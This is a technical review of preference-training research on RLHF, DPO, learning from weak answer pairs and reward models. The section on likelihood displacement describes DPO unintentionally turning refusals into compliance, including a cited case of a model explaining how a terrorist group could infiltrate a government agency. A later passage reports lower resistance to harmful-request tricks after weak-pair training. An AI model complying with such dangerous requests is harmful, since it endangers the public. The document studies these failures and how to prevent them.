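Even perfect judges can lead training to the wrong model if they only rank answers. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, assume unlimited, error-free comparisons. They treat a pretrained model as a collection of strategies for answering, and further training as learning which strategy to use for which question. The model cannot recognise the ideal strategy for every question, so it has to use the same one for many questions.

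Suppose a model has two strategies, one direct and one careful, and is given three questions that it can't tell apart. The table shows two invented sets of values for its answers.

| | Easy question | Another easy question | Hard question | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First case, direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.67 |
| First case, careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Second case, direct | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.77 |
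| Second case, careful | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.47 |

The careful strategy is better on average in the first case, and the direct one is better in the second. But in both cases, a perfect judge prefers the direct answer on the two easy questions and the careful answer on the hard one. The comparisons are identical, so no algorithm given only comparisons can determine which strategy to choose. Ordinary RLHF in effect counts wins, a rule voting theorists call the Borda count, and would choose the direct strategy both times.

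Zhao and colleagues prove that this can happen to any pretrained model and any training algorithm, as long as there are far more possible questions than the model can distinguish. For some set of values, the best model that further training could have produced is better than the one it did produce by a factor that grows at least as fast as $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of strategies.

The proof divides the questions into about $\sqrt m$ groups that the model can barely tell apart, each with a different best strategy. With 100 strategies there are ten groups, and the trained model must use at least one group's best strategy no more than 10% of the time. Suppose questions in that group earn 1 point with their best strategy and almost nothing with any other, while all other questions earn about 0.01 whatever the model does. The trained model then averages at most about 0.02 points, while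 always using that group's best strategy would average about 0.11. The rankings would be the same whichever group contained the 1-point questions.

This is a worst case, and it doesn't show that typical goals are so badly affected. The problem can also be avoided if the judges make the right kind of mistakes. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, an 82 to 18 split implies a reward gap of 1.5, so the frequency of errors shows how much better one answer is. In the theory of Zhao and colleagues, label noise can therefore be informative, and removing it can make the best model impossible to identify.

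But nobody can easily check whether real errors follow this pattern. Zhao and colleagues also consider labellers who choose each answer with probability proportional to its value. Their labels depend only on the ratio between the values, so a question with answers worth 0.01 and 0.02 looks the same as one with answers worth 0.5 and 1, although choosing the worse answer loses fifty times as much value in the second. For these labellers, the possible loss grows at least in proportion to $m$ itself.

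Many preference datasets contain no such information, because they have one label per pair or use a fixed rule. Asking judges for some numerical scores as well would help. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss within a constant factor, while the number of scores it needs grows only as $(\log m)^2$. They also suggest telling labellers to declare a tie unless one answer is much better, which works when success is close to all or nothing.

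### Why reasoning is more exposed

Zhao and colleagues' argument may explain why preference training has worked well for instruction following and safety. A labeller can usually tell from a single answer whether it follows the instructions or refuses a dangerous request, and a model that consistently does so tends to win on most prompts. The careful strategy in the table, by contrast, does well overall but loses most of its individual comparisons.

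Zhao and colleagues think that many useful habits of reasoning are like this. Their main example is backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of work and returns to an earlier step. Most of the backtracking they examined in DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, was unnecessary. But models are poor at detecting their own mistakes, so they may have to backtrack often in order to do it when it matters.

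To see how judges treat backtracking, they took 50 questions from MATH and another test and chose two correct answers to each, one with backtracking and one without. Gemini 2.0 Pro, standing in for a human labeller, preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. It did so both with the labelling instructions from InstructGPT and with a simple request to pick the better answer.

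The experiment probably overstates the problem. Both answers in every pair were correct, so the experiment left out the cases where a labeller should reward backtracking because it leads to the right answer and the direct approach doesn't. It also used a language model as the judge, and a reader might reasonably prefer the shorter of two correct solutions.

The Olmo models' gains on MATH show that comparisons can improve reasoning. This is consistent with Zhao and colleagues' argument when the developer already knows which behaviour to favour. Many of the Olmo pairs follow the rule of preferring the larger Qwen3 model's answer, which can reward that model's habits of reasoning even on questions where a judge would have found them tedious. When AMALIA's developers first used a reward model to pick the preferred answers, their model's performance in mathematics declined.

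## Learning from the difference between two weak answers

In many of the Olmo pairs, the preferred answer came from a strong model, but preference training can improve a model even when both answers in a pair are worse than what it already writes. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained models on pairs of weak answers in which one was usually better than the other. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers. Models got worse when they were trained to imitate the better answers, but improved when they were trained to prefer those answers to the weaker ones.

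More precise estimation can't explain this result, because more imitation data of the same kind would only bring a model closer to the weak models that wrote that data.

### The same answers, imitated or compared

In one experiment, Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, every answer written by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. They trained two Llama models on what remained, using either DPO on the pairs or SFT on the preferred answers alone. In another experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own answers as the preferred ones and answers from a 3B Llama model as the rejected ones, so no preferred answer was better than what the model could already write.

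Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, ran a similar control on questions that a model answers by searching Wikipedia. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on preferred answers from Qwen3-4B and rejected answers from Qwen3-1.7B, both of which are weaker than the models they trained. The table gives average scores over eight general tests for the Llama models and over seven search tests for the other two.

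| Experiment | Model trained | Preferred answers from | Before | After SFT | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | weaker, older models | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | weaker, older models | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Geng and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | the model itself | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 50.7 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
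| Sun and colleagues | Tülu 3 8B | Qwen3 4B | 48.7 | 43.8 | 51.3 |

SFT lowered the average in every row and preference training raised it. The gains are small, and much of the gap between the last two columns comes from the drop caused by SFT. Weak answers don't explain all of that drop, because SFT lowered the 8B Llama model's score by 1.2 points even when the model was trained on its own answers. Geng and colleagues suggest that the model overfitted to those answers. When they swapped the labels in that experiment, so that the smaller model's answers counted as better, DPO lowered the average by 0.7 points. The gain therefore depends on which answer is labelled as better, and DPO training alone doesn't produce it.

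Sun and colleagues used ORPO instead of DPO for the search questions. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss, so the models also learned to imitate the preferred answers. The team kept the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data the same as for SFT alone. Adding the preference term raised scores by 4.4 points for Qwen3 8B and 7.5 for Tülu 3 8B. The control covers only one pair of source models, and the results come from single training runs. When the team retrained other models in the project with different random seeds, scores on one of the search tests varied by about three points.

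Geng and colleagues also ran an artificial experiment in which they measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings per answer before training. SFT on answers with three headings reduced this to 4.4. DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two instead raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the labels lowered the number to 1.1, and when both answers had three headings, it stayed at about six. DPO on the original pairs had taught the model to write more headings, and it wrote far more than any example in the data contained.

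Robotics researchers had already seen this kind of extrapolation. In 2019, Brown and colleagues showed that a program could learn a reward from ranked demonstrations, none of them very good, and then use reinforcement learning to maximise it. On simulated robots and Atari games, the programs often outperformed the best demonstration. A program can learn from the ranking which changes improve performance, and then take those changes further than the best demonstration did.

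### What cancels in the DPO gradient

The DPO gradient shows why a preferred answer's faults matter less than they do in SFT. For one pair, an SFT step on the preferred answer moves the parameters along $\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)$. Differentiating the DPO loss gives a step along

$$\beta\,\sigma\big(s_\theta(y_l)-s_\theta(y_w)\big)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

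The sigmoid affects only the size of the step, giving more weight to pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. The bracket sets the direction, and anything that contributes equally to both gradients cancels out.

Suppose two weak answers to a maths problem open with the same false statement, and only the preferred one goes on to check its result. SFT on the preferred answer trains the model both to make the false statement and to check. In DPO, the gradients from the two openings cancel because they contain the same tokens after the same prompt. The remaining gradient pushes the model towards the check and away from whatever the rejected answer has in its place.

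After the two answers diverge, the cancellation is only approximate, because the same fault in different words moves the parameters in somewhat different directions. Over a large dataset, shared faults still roughly cancel on average. If 70% of preferred answers and 70% of rejected answers are too vague, the pushes towards and away from vagueness roughly balance. If only half of the preferred answers but 70% of the rejected ones are too vague, the net push is away from vagueness.

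This fits the closed-form solution to the RLHF objective, in which training reweights the reference model's answers. The compared answers only have to show which traits should get a higher reward, so a weaker model can write them.

### A proof for a simple classifier

Geng and colleagues proved that weak pairs can improve a stronger model in logistic regression, a much simpler setting than language. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the correct answer, yes or no, depends on which side of a flat boundary $x$ falls on. A vector $\theta^*$ perpendicular to the boundary describes the correct rule, and each model is also a vector. A model's accuracy depends only on the angle between it and $\theta^*$. A model at 36 degrees is right 80% of the time, at 54 degrees 70%, and at 72 degrees 60%.

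The student model learns to prefer one teacher's answers $y_c$ to a weaker teacher's answers $y_r$. With the simple loss $-[\log p_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y_r\mid x)]$, each training step is proportional to $(y_c-y_r)\,x$, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. If the teachers agree, the step is zero, even when both are wrong. The average step points along the difference between the teachers' vectors, each scaled to length one.

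Let $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ be the cosines of the angles between $\theta^*$ and the student, the better teacher and the weaker teacher. Let $u_0$, $u_c$ and $u_r$ be the parts of their scaled vectors perpendicular to $\theta^*$, which represent their errors. Training improves the student if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,\langle u_0,\;u_c-u_r\rangle>0.$$

The first term is the benefit from the teachers' difference in accuracy, and this benefit shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The second term is the harm done if the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's error. The proof also requires a large enough $d$, batches that grow with $d$, a small learning rate, and training that stops at the right time.

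Neither teacher has to be as good as the student. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, they are nearly perpendicular to the student's errors in high dimensions, so the harmful term is usually small. For a student with 80% accuracy and teachers with 70% and 60%, at least 90% of teacher pairs help once the dimension $d$ exceeds 2,000.

The theorem gives the direction of the change but little information about its size. The table shows the size for this student and these teachers, assuming exact average steps. These figures follow from the same geometry but are not in the paper.

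| Errors of the three models | Imitating the 70% teacher: best point | Imitating: after long training | Learning from the difference: best point | Learning from the difference: after long training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 81.8% | 70% | 80.2% | 57% |
| All in the same direction | 80% | 70% | 100% | 85% |

When the errors are unrelated, the difference between the teachers helps by only 0.2 points. A little imitation helps more, because combining two models with unrelated errors averages some of the errors away. When all three models err in the same direction, imitation hurts from the first step. Subtracting the weaker teacher from the better one then gives a direction that leads away from the shared error, and following it to the best stopping point removes the student's error completely.

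The theorem therefore shows that comparing weak teachers can help a stronger student, but explaining why imitating them does worse requires assuming that the teachers share errors. Language models probably do share many errors, since they learn from much of the same text. Real models won't match either row exactly, and a perfect score is an artefact of having only one kind of error.

### Matching a stronger dataset

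Geng and colleagues then tried weak pairs in a full training pipeline, starting from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The official preference data for that model contain answers from models of up to 72 billion parameters, which GPT-4o scored at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but generated every preferred answer with one small model and every rejected answer with a smaller model of the same family. They used no judge because they assumed that the larger model's answer is usually better.

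| Model | GSM8K | MATH | Average of 11 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-SFT, before preference training | 76.0 | 31.2 | 57.2 |
| After DPO, Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 81.5 | 40.9 | 61.1 |
| After DPO, Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 79.8 | 39.9 | 59.3 |
| After DPO, Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 83.4 | 42.6 | 63.4 |
| After DPO, official Tulu 3 preference data | 84.2 | 42.6 | 63.0 |

The best of the three small pairs roughly matched the official data, finishing 0.4 points ahead, which is too little to call it better, especially after picking the best of three. GPT-4o had rated the official preferred answers much higher, at 4.44 out of 5 on average compared with 3.98. A similar recipe raised OLMo-2-7B-SFT's average from 50.0 to 55.0, about the same as the 54.8 from that model's own preference data.

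These gains are better evidence for learning from weak answers when the model that wrote the preferred answers scored below the student. On GSM8K, the Llama 3B model scored 75.7, slightly below the student, yet training on its pairs raised the student's score by 5.5 points to 81.5. The Qwen 1.5B model scored only 66.2, and the student still gained 3.8 points. On MATH, all three models that wrote preferred answers scored higher than the student. Qwen 2.5 3B scored 63.1, about twice the student's 31.2, so the student could have gained simply by learning from a stronger model.

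The size rule mislabels many individual pairs. It agreed with GPT-4o on 80.5% of the Qwen 3B and 1.5B pairs, and relabelling those pairs with GPT-4o gave a similar average of 62.9. When Sun and colleagues checked their labels against known answers, exactly one answer was correct in only about a fifth of the school arithmetic pairs, and the larger model had written it in two-thirds of those cases. Their best set preferred answers from a 7B model distilled from DeepSeek R1 over answers from the 1.5B version. DPO on that set still raised Qwen3 8B's average over four reasoning tests from 72.5 to 77.2, although the 7B model itself scored 67.2.

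### Pushing down the rejected answer

The subtraction in the bracket of the DPO gradient cancels the strengths that two answers share as well as their faults. If both answers are polite and correctly formatted, the bracket does not reinforce those qualities. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-probabilities, so it can fall while both answers become less likely, as long as the rejected one's log-probability falls faster. *Unintentional Unalignment*, by Razin, Malladi and colleagues, calls this likelihood displacement, because the lost probability has to go to some other answer.

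Suppose a model can respond to a dangerous request with a blunt refusal, a gentle refusal or compliance. A single parameter $\theta$ controls how strongly it refuses, and the probabilities of the three responses are proportional to $e^{2\theta}$, $e^{\theta}$ and $1$. The data contain one comparison, in which the gentle refusal beats the blunt one. DPO can fit this comparison only by lowering $\theta$. The table uses $\beta=1$ and starts from $\theta=2$.

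| $\theta$ | Blunt refusal (rejected) | Gentle refusal (preferred) | Compliance | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% | 0.69 |
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.13 |
| −2 | 1.6% | 11.7% | 86.7% | 0.02 |

The preferred answer becomes more likely at first and then loses all of that gain, while the training loss keeps falling. By the end, the model usually complies with requests, although both answers in the data were refusals.

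Something similar can happen in real models. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) repeats an example from Razin, Malladi and colleagues in which Gemma-2B-it initially refuses to explain how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, but DPO can make it comply. The risk is greatest when the two answers are similar. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) introduces a measure of how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Dropping the pairs with the highest values prevented the failure.

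Later work suggests that displacement is common. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers on DPO's tendency to drive the probabilities of both answers towards zero. In experiments on models that also process images, *ACPO* (2026) found that the implied reward of preferred answers rose briefly under DPO and then fell steadily, much like the gentle refusal in the table. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) describes earlier analyses in which DPO mainly lowered the probability of rejected answers instead of raising that of preferred ones. One reason may be that a log-probability can't rise above zero but can fall without limit, so there is always more to gain by lowering the rejected answer's probability.

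A model with a separate parameter for every answer would not have this problem. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) derives a rule under which a single DPO step makes an answer more likely if it wins more often than the current model predicts. In a neural network, answers share parameters, so making one answer less likely can also make similar answers less likely.

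When the student can already write something better than the preferred answer, that answer's probability should fall. Whether the fall does harm depends on which answers become more likely instead. Geng and colleagues found that training on pairs in which Qwen 2.5 72B beat the 32B or 14B model lowered the student's average score, and that both answers became less likely during training. They suspect that the student was learning to avoid answers much better than its own.

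Also training the model to imitate the preferred answer can help it keep that answer's strengths. In early tests by Sun and colleagues, DPO reduced the share of correctly formatted search attempts from 97% to 83%, even though the team had filtered the preferred answers for correct formatting. Switching to ORPO, which includes an SFT term, restored the share to 97%.

### When the difference stops helping

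Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets by pairing seven Qwen 2.5 models of different sizes in every possible way. With DPO, the student's performance improved as the quality gap between the two answers widened, then levelled off once the gap reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's five-point scale. The quality of the preferred answer also mattered, but little once it matched the student's. With SFT, the gains kept growing with the quality of the answers, and only answers from models stronger than the student helped. DPO with preferred answers from the 3B model still beat SFT on answers from the 72B model. However, the student, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, had already gone through SFT on strong examples, so it may have had little to gain from more.

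*Olmo 3* relies on a wide gap, which is why it takes its rejected answers from such a small model. But a wide gap helps only if the preferred answers are better in the way the developer wants. Qwen 2.5 3B is better than the 1.5B model on most tests but easier to trick into answering harmful requests. After DPO on their answers, Tülu-3-8B-SFT's average score for resisting such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The official preference data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the prompts may be part of the cause. Sun and colleagues found that pairs from ZeroSearch, a family of search models trained on simulated search results, lowered Qwen3 8B's score on one search test by 1.3 points, although the preferred answers came from the larger ZeroSearch model.

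The difference may also lie mostly in style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculated how well a single feature of style predicts the label when the same two models write every pair. If the preferred model uses the feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected model in a share $p_r$, independently of each other, guessing from that feature alone is right with probability

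$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If one model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the other in 30%, bullet points predict the label 75% of the time. More data from the same two models doesn't make them less predictive. A feature can also be equally common in both models' answers overall and still predict the label within each subject. Suppose the preferred model uses a feature in 90% of maths answers and 50% of programming answers, while the rejected model uses it in 50% of maths answers and 90% of programming answers. With equal numbers of maths and programming answers, the feature doesn't help predict the label overall, but it predicts the label 70% of the time within each subject. A language model can easily tell maths from programming, so it could learn this pattern.

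This weakness seemed to matter in their experiments. They took a preference dataset made for a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, in which a judge had ranked answers from many models, and regenerated the answers with one large and one small model. Training on the original data raised the OLMo model's average score on four tests by 4.8 points, while training on data from a single pair lowered it by 0.1 points, averaged over pairs from several model families. Six other models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, also gained less from a Qwen3 4B and 0.6B pair than from the original data, and about half of them got worse. Using more models to write the answers, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models tested.

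These results conflict with the success of single pairs on Tülu-3-8B-SFT and OLMo-2-7B-SFT. The experiments differ in their students, prompts and source models, so it's hard to say which difference explains the conflict. At the least, a single pair of weak models is not a reliable substitute for varied preference data.

Style is unlikely to explain all of the gains from weak pairs. GSM8K and MATH are scored on the final answer, and the preferred answers in the best Qwen pairs were slightly shorter on average than the rejected ones (709 tokens compared with 777). But when Geng and colleagues read the pairs, they found some in which the 3B model worked step by step while the 1.5B model gave only an answer, so some of the gains in mathematics may again come from showing more working.

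## Learning to judge first, then to generate

Unlike DPO, RLHF uses a separate reward model. It usually works better than DPO, although it uses no additional human judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) concluded that this is because judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, so learning to judge first makes better use of limited data. Other researchers give more weight to practice on the model's own answers, and some of their experiments are hard to explain without it.

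### Why the longer route should not help

Under the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, processing data can't add information. A reward model is computed from the comparisons, so it can't contain more information about the labellers' preferences than the comparisons do. Sampling new answers doesn't add any either, because the reward model labels them instead of a person.

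Swamy and colleagues formalised this as a theorem. Any language model defines a reward, the log-probability of an answer, $r_\pi(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x)$. They call this a local reward model because it is a sum of one term per token. A global reward model, the usual kind, reads the whole answer and outputs one number. The theorem assumes that both kinds can express exactly the same reward functions, that training always finds the best fit, and that the best fit is unique. It also leaves out the reference model, so RLHF maximises the reward plus the entropy, a measure of output spread. Under these assumptions, fitting the language model directly to the preferences produces the same model as first fitting a reward model and then running RLHF.

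The proof has two steps. Direct fitting minimises the reward-model loss over local rewards, and the first stage of RLHF minimises the same loss over global rewards. Since the two sets of rewards are identical, so is the best fit, $\hat r(y)=\log\hat\pi(y\mid x)$. In the second stage, the best model has probabilities proportional to $e^{\hat r(y)}$, which gives

$$\frac{e^{\hat r(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\hat r(y')}}=\frac{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}{\sum_{y'}\hat\pi(y'\mid x)}=\hat\pi(y\mid x).$$

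The second stage therefore produces the same model as direct fitting. In the South Africa example, 82% of labellers prefer the Ramaphosa answer, so direct fitting gives that answer a probability of 0.82. A reward model learns a reward gap of 1.5, which the second stage converts back into a probability of 0.82.

The result holds for any number of comparisons and any choice of answers to compare. With a reference model, the same argument shows that RLHF is equivalent to DPO, except in cases like Gopalan and colleagues' counterexample, where the language model can't represent the best solution.

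### Five explanations that fall short

To see how far practice departs from the theorem, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using the comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues' project. They used DPO for both the offline and online versions, so that differences between DPO and PPO couldn't affect the result. The offline version trained directly on the human comparisons. For the online version, they fitted a reward model to those comparisons, starting from the same SFT model. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained on the best and the worst. Other DPO settings were the same in both versions.

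With GPT-4o as the judge, the online models had clearly higher win rates. Both versions trained for the same number of steps, so more training doesn't explain the difference. A round of online DPO also improved a finished offline model, using a reward model fitted to the same comparisons that the offline model had already trained on. A second pass of offline DPO with the same number of steps helped less.

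Swamy and colleagues first considered whether feedback on a model's own current answers, known as on-policy data, is valuable in itself. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) had concluded that it is, after testing several alternative explanations in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. Swamy's team objects that a reward model supplies the labels, so the new data contain no new information about human preferences. In principle, one could even use the reward model to calculate the best language model without sampling from it. The team also proves that on-policy answers are useless in one case. If training uses a simple linear loss and treats every human-written example as the winner and the model's own answer as the loser, the average step is the same as in SFT, because the model's own answers cancel out on average for the same reason that a baseline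 does. This proof applies only when nobody judges the answers, and the team ran no experiment that directly tests the value of on-policy data.

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives another explanation, which is that DPO doesn't keep the language model close enough to the reference model. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes. But adding the missing penalty to DPO doesn't close the whole gap, and some methods without any such penalty do well. Their own online and offline versions used the same form of penalty.

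Perhaps online training is an easier optimisation problem. Redundant data can make a problem easier to solve, just as extra numbers make a Sudoku easier even when it already has only one solution. To test this, the team added prompts from the SFT dataset and had the reward model label the model's summaries of those posts. This nearly tripled the training data but hardly changed the win rate.

Online training might also have an advantage because reward models make better use of varied data than language models do. The human comparisons covered summaries from many sources, so the team tested this with a narrower dataset, in which the SFT model wrote every summary and GPT-4o picked the winners. A round of online DPO still improved the offline model, so the online advantage doesn't depend on varied data, though such data may still help reward models.

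Finally, reward models might generalise better to unfamiliar answers. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, found that online training has an advantage when the best answers lie outside the preference data, which would make sense if reward models generalise well. Swamy and colleagues confirmed that global reward models are better than local ones at picking the best of many new summaries, and that DPO's implied rewards are worst. But the three ranked in the same order on held-out comparisons similar to the training data, so better generalisation does not explain why a global reward model learns more from the same data in the first place.

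### Why judging may be easier than writing

Checking a Sudoku solution is much easier than finding one. Language tasks may have a similar generation-verification gap, in which learning to judge an answer is easier than learning to produce one.

Suppose a writer considers four facts in order, including or skipping each, and a judge accepts any summary that contains exactly two of them. The judge only has to count. A writer that produces each of the six acceptable summaries equally often needs all these probabilities:

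| Facts considered | Facts included | Probability of including the next one |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 |

Each probability depends on all the ways of finishing the summary. If there were ten facts and the judge required five, the table would have 35 rows, but the judge would still only have to count. A short formula generates this table, but nobody has such a formula for good prose.

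Like a writer, a language model has to choose each token so that it fits the rest of the answer. DPO has the same difficulty because its implied reward is built from the model's next-token probabilities, so fitting that reward to the comparisons means learning to write. Calculating a language model's implied reward only requires taking logarithms, but finding the best language model for a given reward requires reinforcement learning.

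This alone doesn't explain why a reward model needs less data, since it is usually as large a network as the language model. Swamy and colleagues point out that large networks tend to learn simple functions when simple functions fit the data. The first stage of RLHF then finds a simple judge, and the second only needs to consider language models that are optimal for some simple judge. They prove that RLHF gives the same result as fitting the comparisons directly within this smaller set of models, provided that the language model can represent the second stage's best solution exactly and the reward implied by that solution is also simple.

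In an experiment on summarization, a reward model much smaller than the language model was nearly as good at picking the best of the language model's summaries as one of the same size, and a much larger reward model was no better. This fits the theory that summaries are easier to judge than to write, although noisy labels could also prevent larger reward models from doing better.

They then narrowed the gap in two ways. In one experiment, the summaries were only two words long, so writing them required almost no planning. Online DPO improved on offline DPO by only about one percentage point. In the other, they replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, which scores how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a particular human summary. Calculating this score requires knowing the human summary, and anyone who knew it could write it out. Online DPO did not improve the score, but a second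 pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so there was still room to improve.

The theory predicts both results, but the two-word result has another explanation. There are far fewer good two-word summaries than long ones, so a fixed dataset can include most of them, and online sampling has less to add. The ROUGE-L test is cleaner because its offline pairs came from the SFT model's own summaries. Still, it mainly shows that a reward model helps little when it can't learn to judge the task.

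Better reward models also don't always produce better policies. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared reward models on 12 simulated control tasks. Some reward models predicted preferences markedly better than others, but the policies trained with them performed about equally well. The tasks didn't involve language, and training used a fixed dataset of actions, so the result doesn't refute the theory. But it does mean that a language model's higher win rate can't be explained just by showing that its reward model predicts held-out comparisons better.

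### A smaller search and its variance

This mechanism is a form of variance reduction. When the search covers fewer models, its result generally depends less on which comparisons the developer happened to collect, so the estimator variance is lower. Restricting the search may also introduce bias if no simple judge matches the labellers' real preferences.

The reduction can be much larger than the one from noisy comparisons in Jourdan and colleagues' model, because learning to judge may require estimating far fewer unknowns. With $k$ unknowns and $N$ comparisons, the expected KL divergence is approximately $k/(2N)$ when $N$ is large. After 1,000 comparisons, this is 0.0175 for a writer with 35 separate probabilities to learn, and 0.0005 for a judge that only has to learn how much labellers care about the count.

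A robotics paper, *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), summarises theorems that compare imitation and judging in a similar way. If experts solve the same task in different ways, imitating $n$ of their solutions leaves a shortfall in reward of at least the order of $\sigma_e/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_e$ measures how much their solutions vary. Fitting a judge to the rewards of the same solutions has an expected error of at most the order of $H/n$, where $H$ is the length of a solution. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the judge's error is sure to be smaller than the imitator's once $n$ exceeds $(H/\sigma_e)^2$. For solutions of 100 steps and $\sigma_e=1$, that is 10,000 examples. With fewer examples, we can't tell from these formulas which is better. With unlimited data, both errors disappear.

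Swamy and colleagues predict the same for RLHF and DPO. With unlimited comparisons, direct fitting would learn everything about how to write, and a separate reward model would no longer have an advantage. Their experiments show no sign of this yet. When they trained on different fractions of the comparisons, the online models' lead stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points.

The simplest variance account predicts that the lead should shrink with more data, but it stays constant. If both methods' errors fell as $1/\sqrt n$, four times as much data would halve the lead. Swamy and colleagues reply that more data may also let the reward model become more complicated while remaining simpler than the corresponding language model. They suspect that the lead on summarisation would disappear only with far more comparisons than the dataset contains. That is possible, but it makes the prediction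 hard to test. A lasting bias in DPO would also keep the lead from shrinking, so a constant lead doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Answers missing from the data

Song and colleagues explain RLHF's advantage by coverage, meaning how well the compared answers represent those that a trained model might give. They assume that the answers come from the reference model and measure coverage by the largest ratio

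$$C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

If a trained model always gives an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, the ratio of the two probabilities is 100. The larger this ratio is, the more a small average error in the learned reward can matter, because the trained model may concentrate on the answers where the error is large. Song and colleagues prove that the loss in performance is at most of the order of $C\sqrt\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error and $C$ is a bound on the ratio. For DPO, the bound has to hold for every possible language model, while for RLHF it only has to hold for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

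The difference arises because DPO controls only the probabilities of answers in the data. Suppose the reference model gives two equally good answers half the time each and never gives a third. With $\beta=1$, DPO could lower both answers' implied rewards by 0.1, a small error. Their probabilities would then add up to only about 90%, and the third answer would get the rest. Lowering both implied rewards by 5 would give the third answer more than 99%. Neither change would affect the DPO loss, which depends only on the difference between the two implied rewards.

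The model that maximizes the RLHF objective can't drift this far if the reward model's outputs lie between $-R$ and $R$. The reference model has no KL penalty, so the best model's penalty can't exceed the reward it gains over the reference, which is at most $2R$. The penalty is $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference, so that divergence is at most $2R/\beta$.

To test the idea, Song and colleagues added the missing penalty to DPO, calculated on answers that the model wrote during training. Their method, HyPO, needs no labels for these answers. On Reddit summaries, it raised the win rate from 42.2% to 46.4% for a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence from the reference fell by 40% and 29%, respectively. HyPO still had a lower win rate than PPO achieved in earlier work, so controlling drift seems to explain part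 of RLHF's advantage.

Coverage in real language models is probably poor. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) cites an RLHF run in which the trained model gave its answers, on average, more than $e^{25}$ (about 72 billion) times the probability they had under the starting model. The paper also reports a KL divergence of 456 between two Gemma models, with 7 and 2 billion parameters. A developer might use one such model to write the data and train the other on it. Ratios this large make the guarantee for DPO almost meaningless, and the one for RLHF may not be much better. Song and colleagues acknowledge that even a model with a bounded KL divergence can have an enormous ratio.

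### Practising on current answers

Tang and colleagues changed only the order of the training data, and coverage alone doesn't explain the result. They trained T5 models with 770 million parameters using IPO, a relative of DPO that aims for a fixed gap between the winning and losing responses. A larger model, with 11 billion parameters, stood in for human judges. On four public datasets, online training gave higher win rates than offline training at the same KL divergence from the SFT model.

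The team then saved every pair of answers and every label from an online run, shuffled them, and trained a new model on them offline. Training on these data in their original order reproduces the online run exactly, and shuffling them slightly did not hurt performance. In random order, they were little better than the original offline data, except on a dataset of chat comparisons, where they nearly matched the online run.

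The shuffled data contained the same answers and the same labels from the same preference model, so neither coverage nor a better judge can explain why the results were worse. The likely cause is that the answers no longer matched what the model was writing at the time. This also answers the objection that on-policy data contain no new information. Even if that is true, training can use the same information better when the answers match what the model is currently writing.

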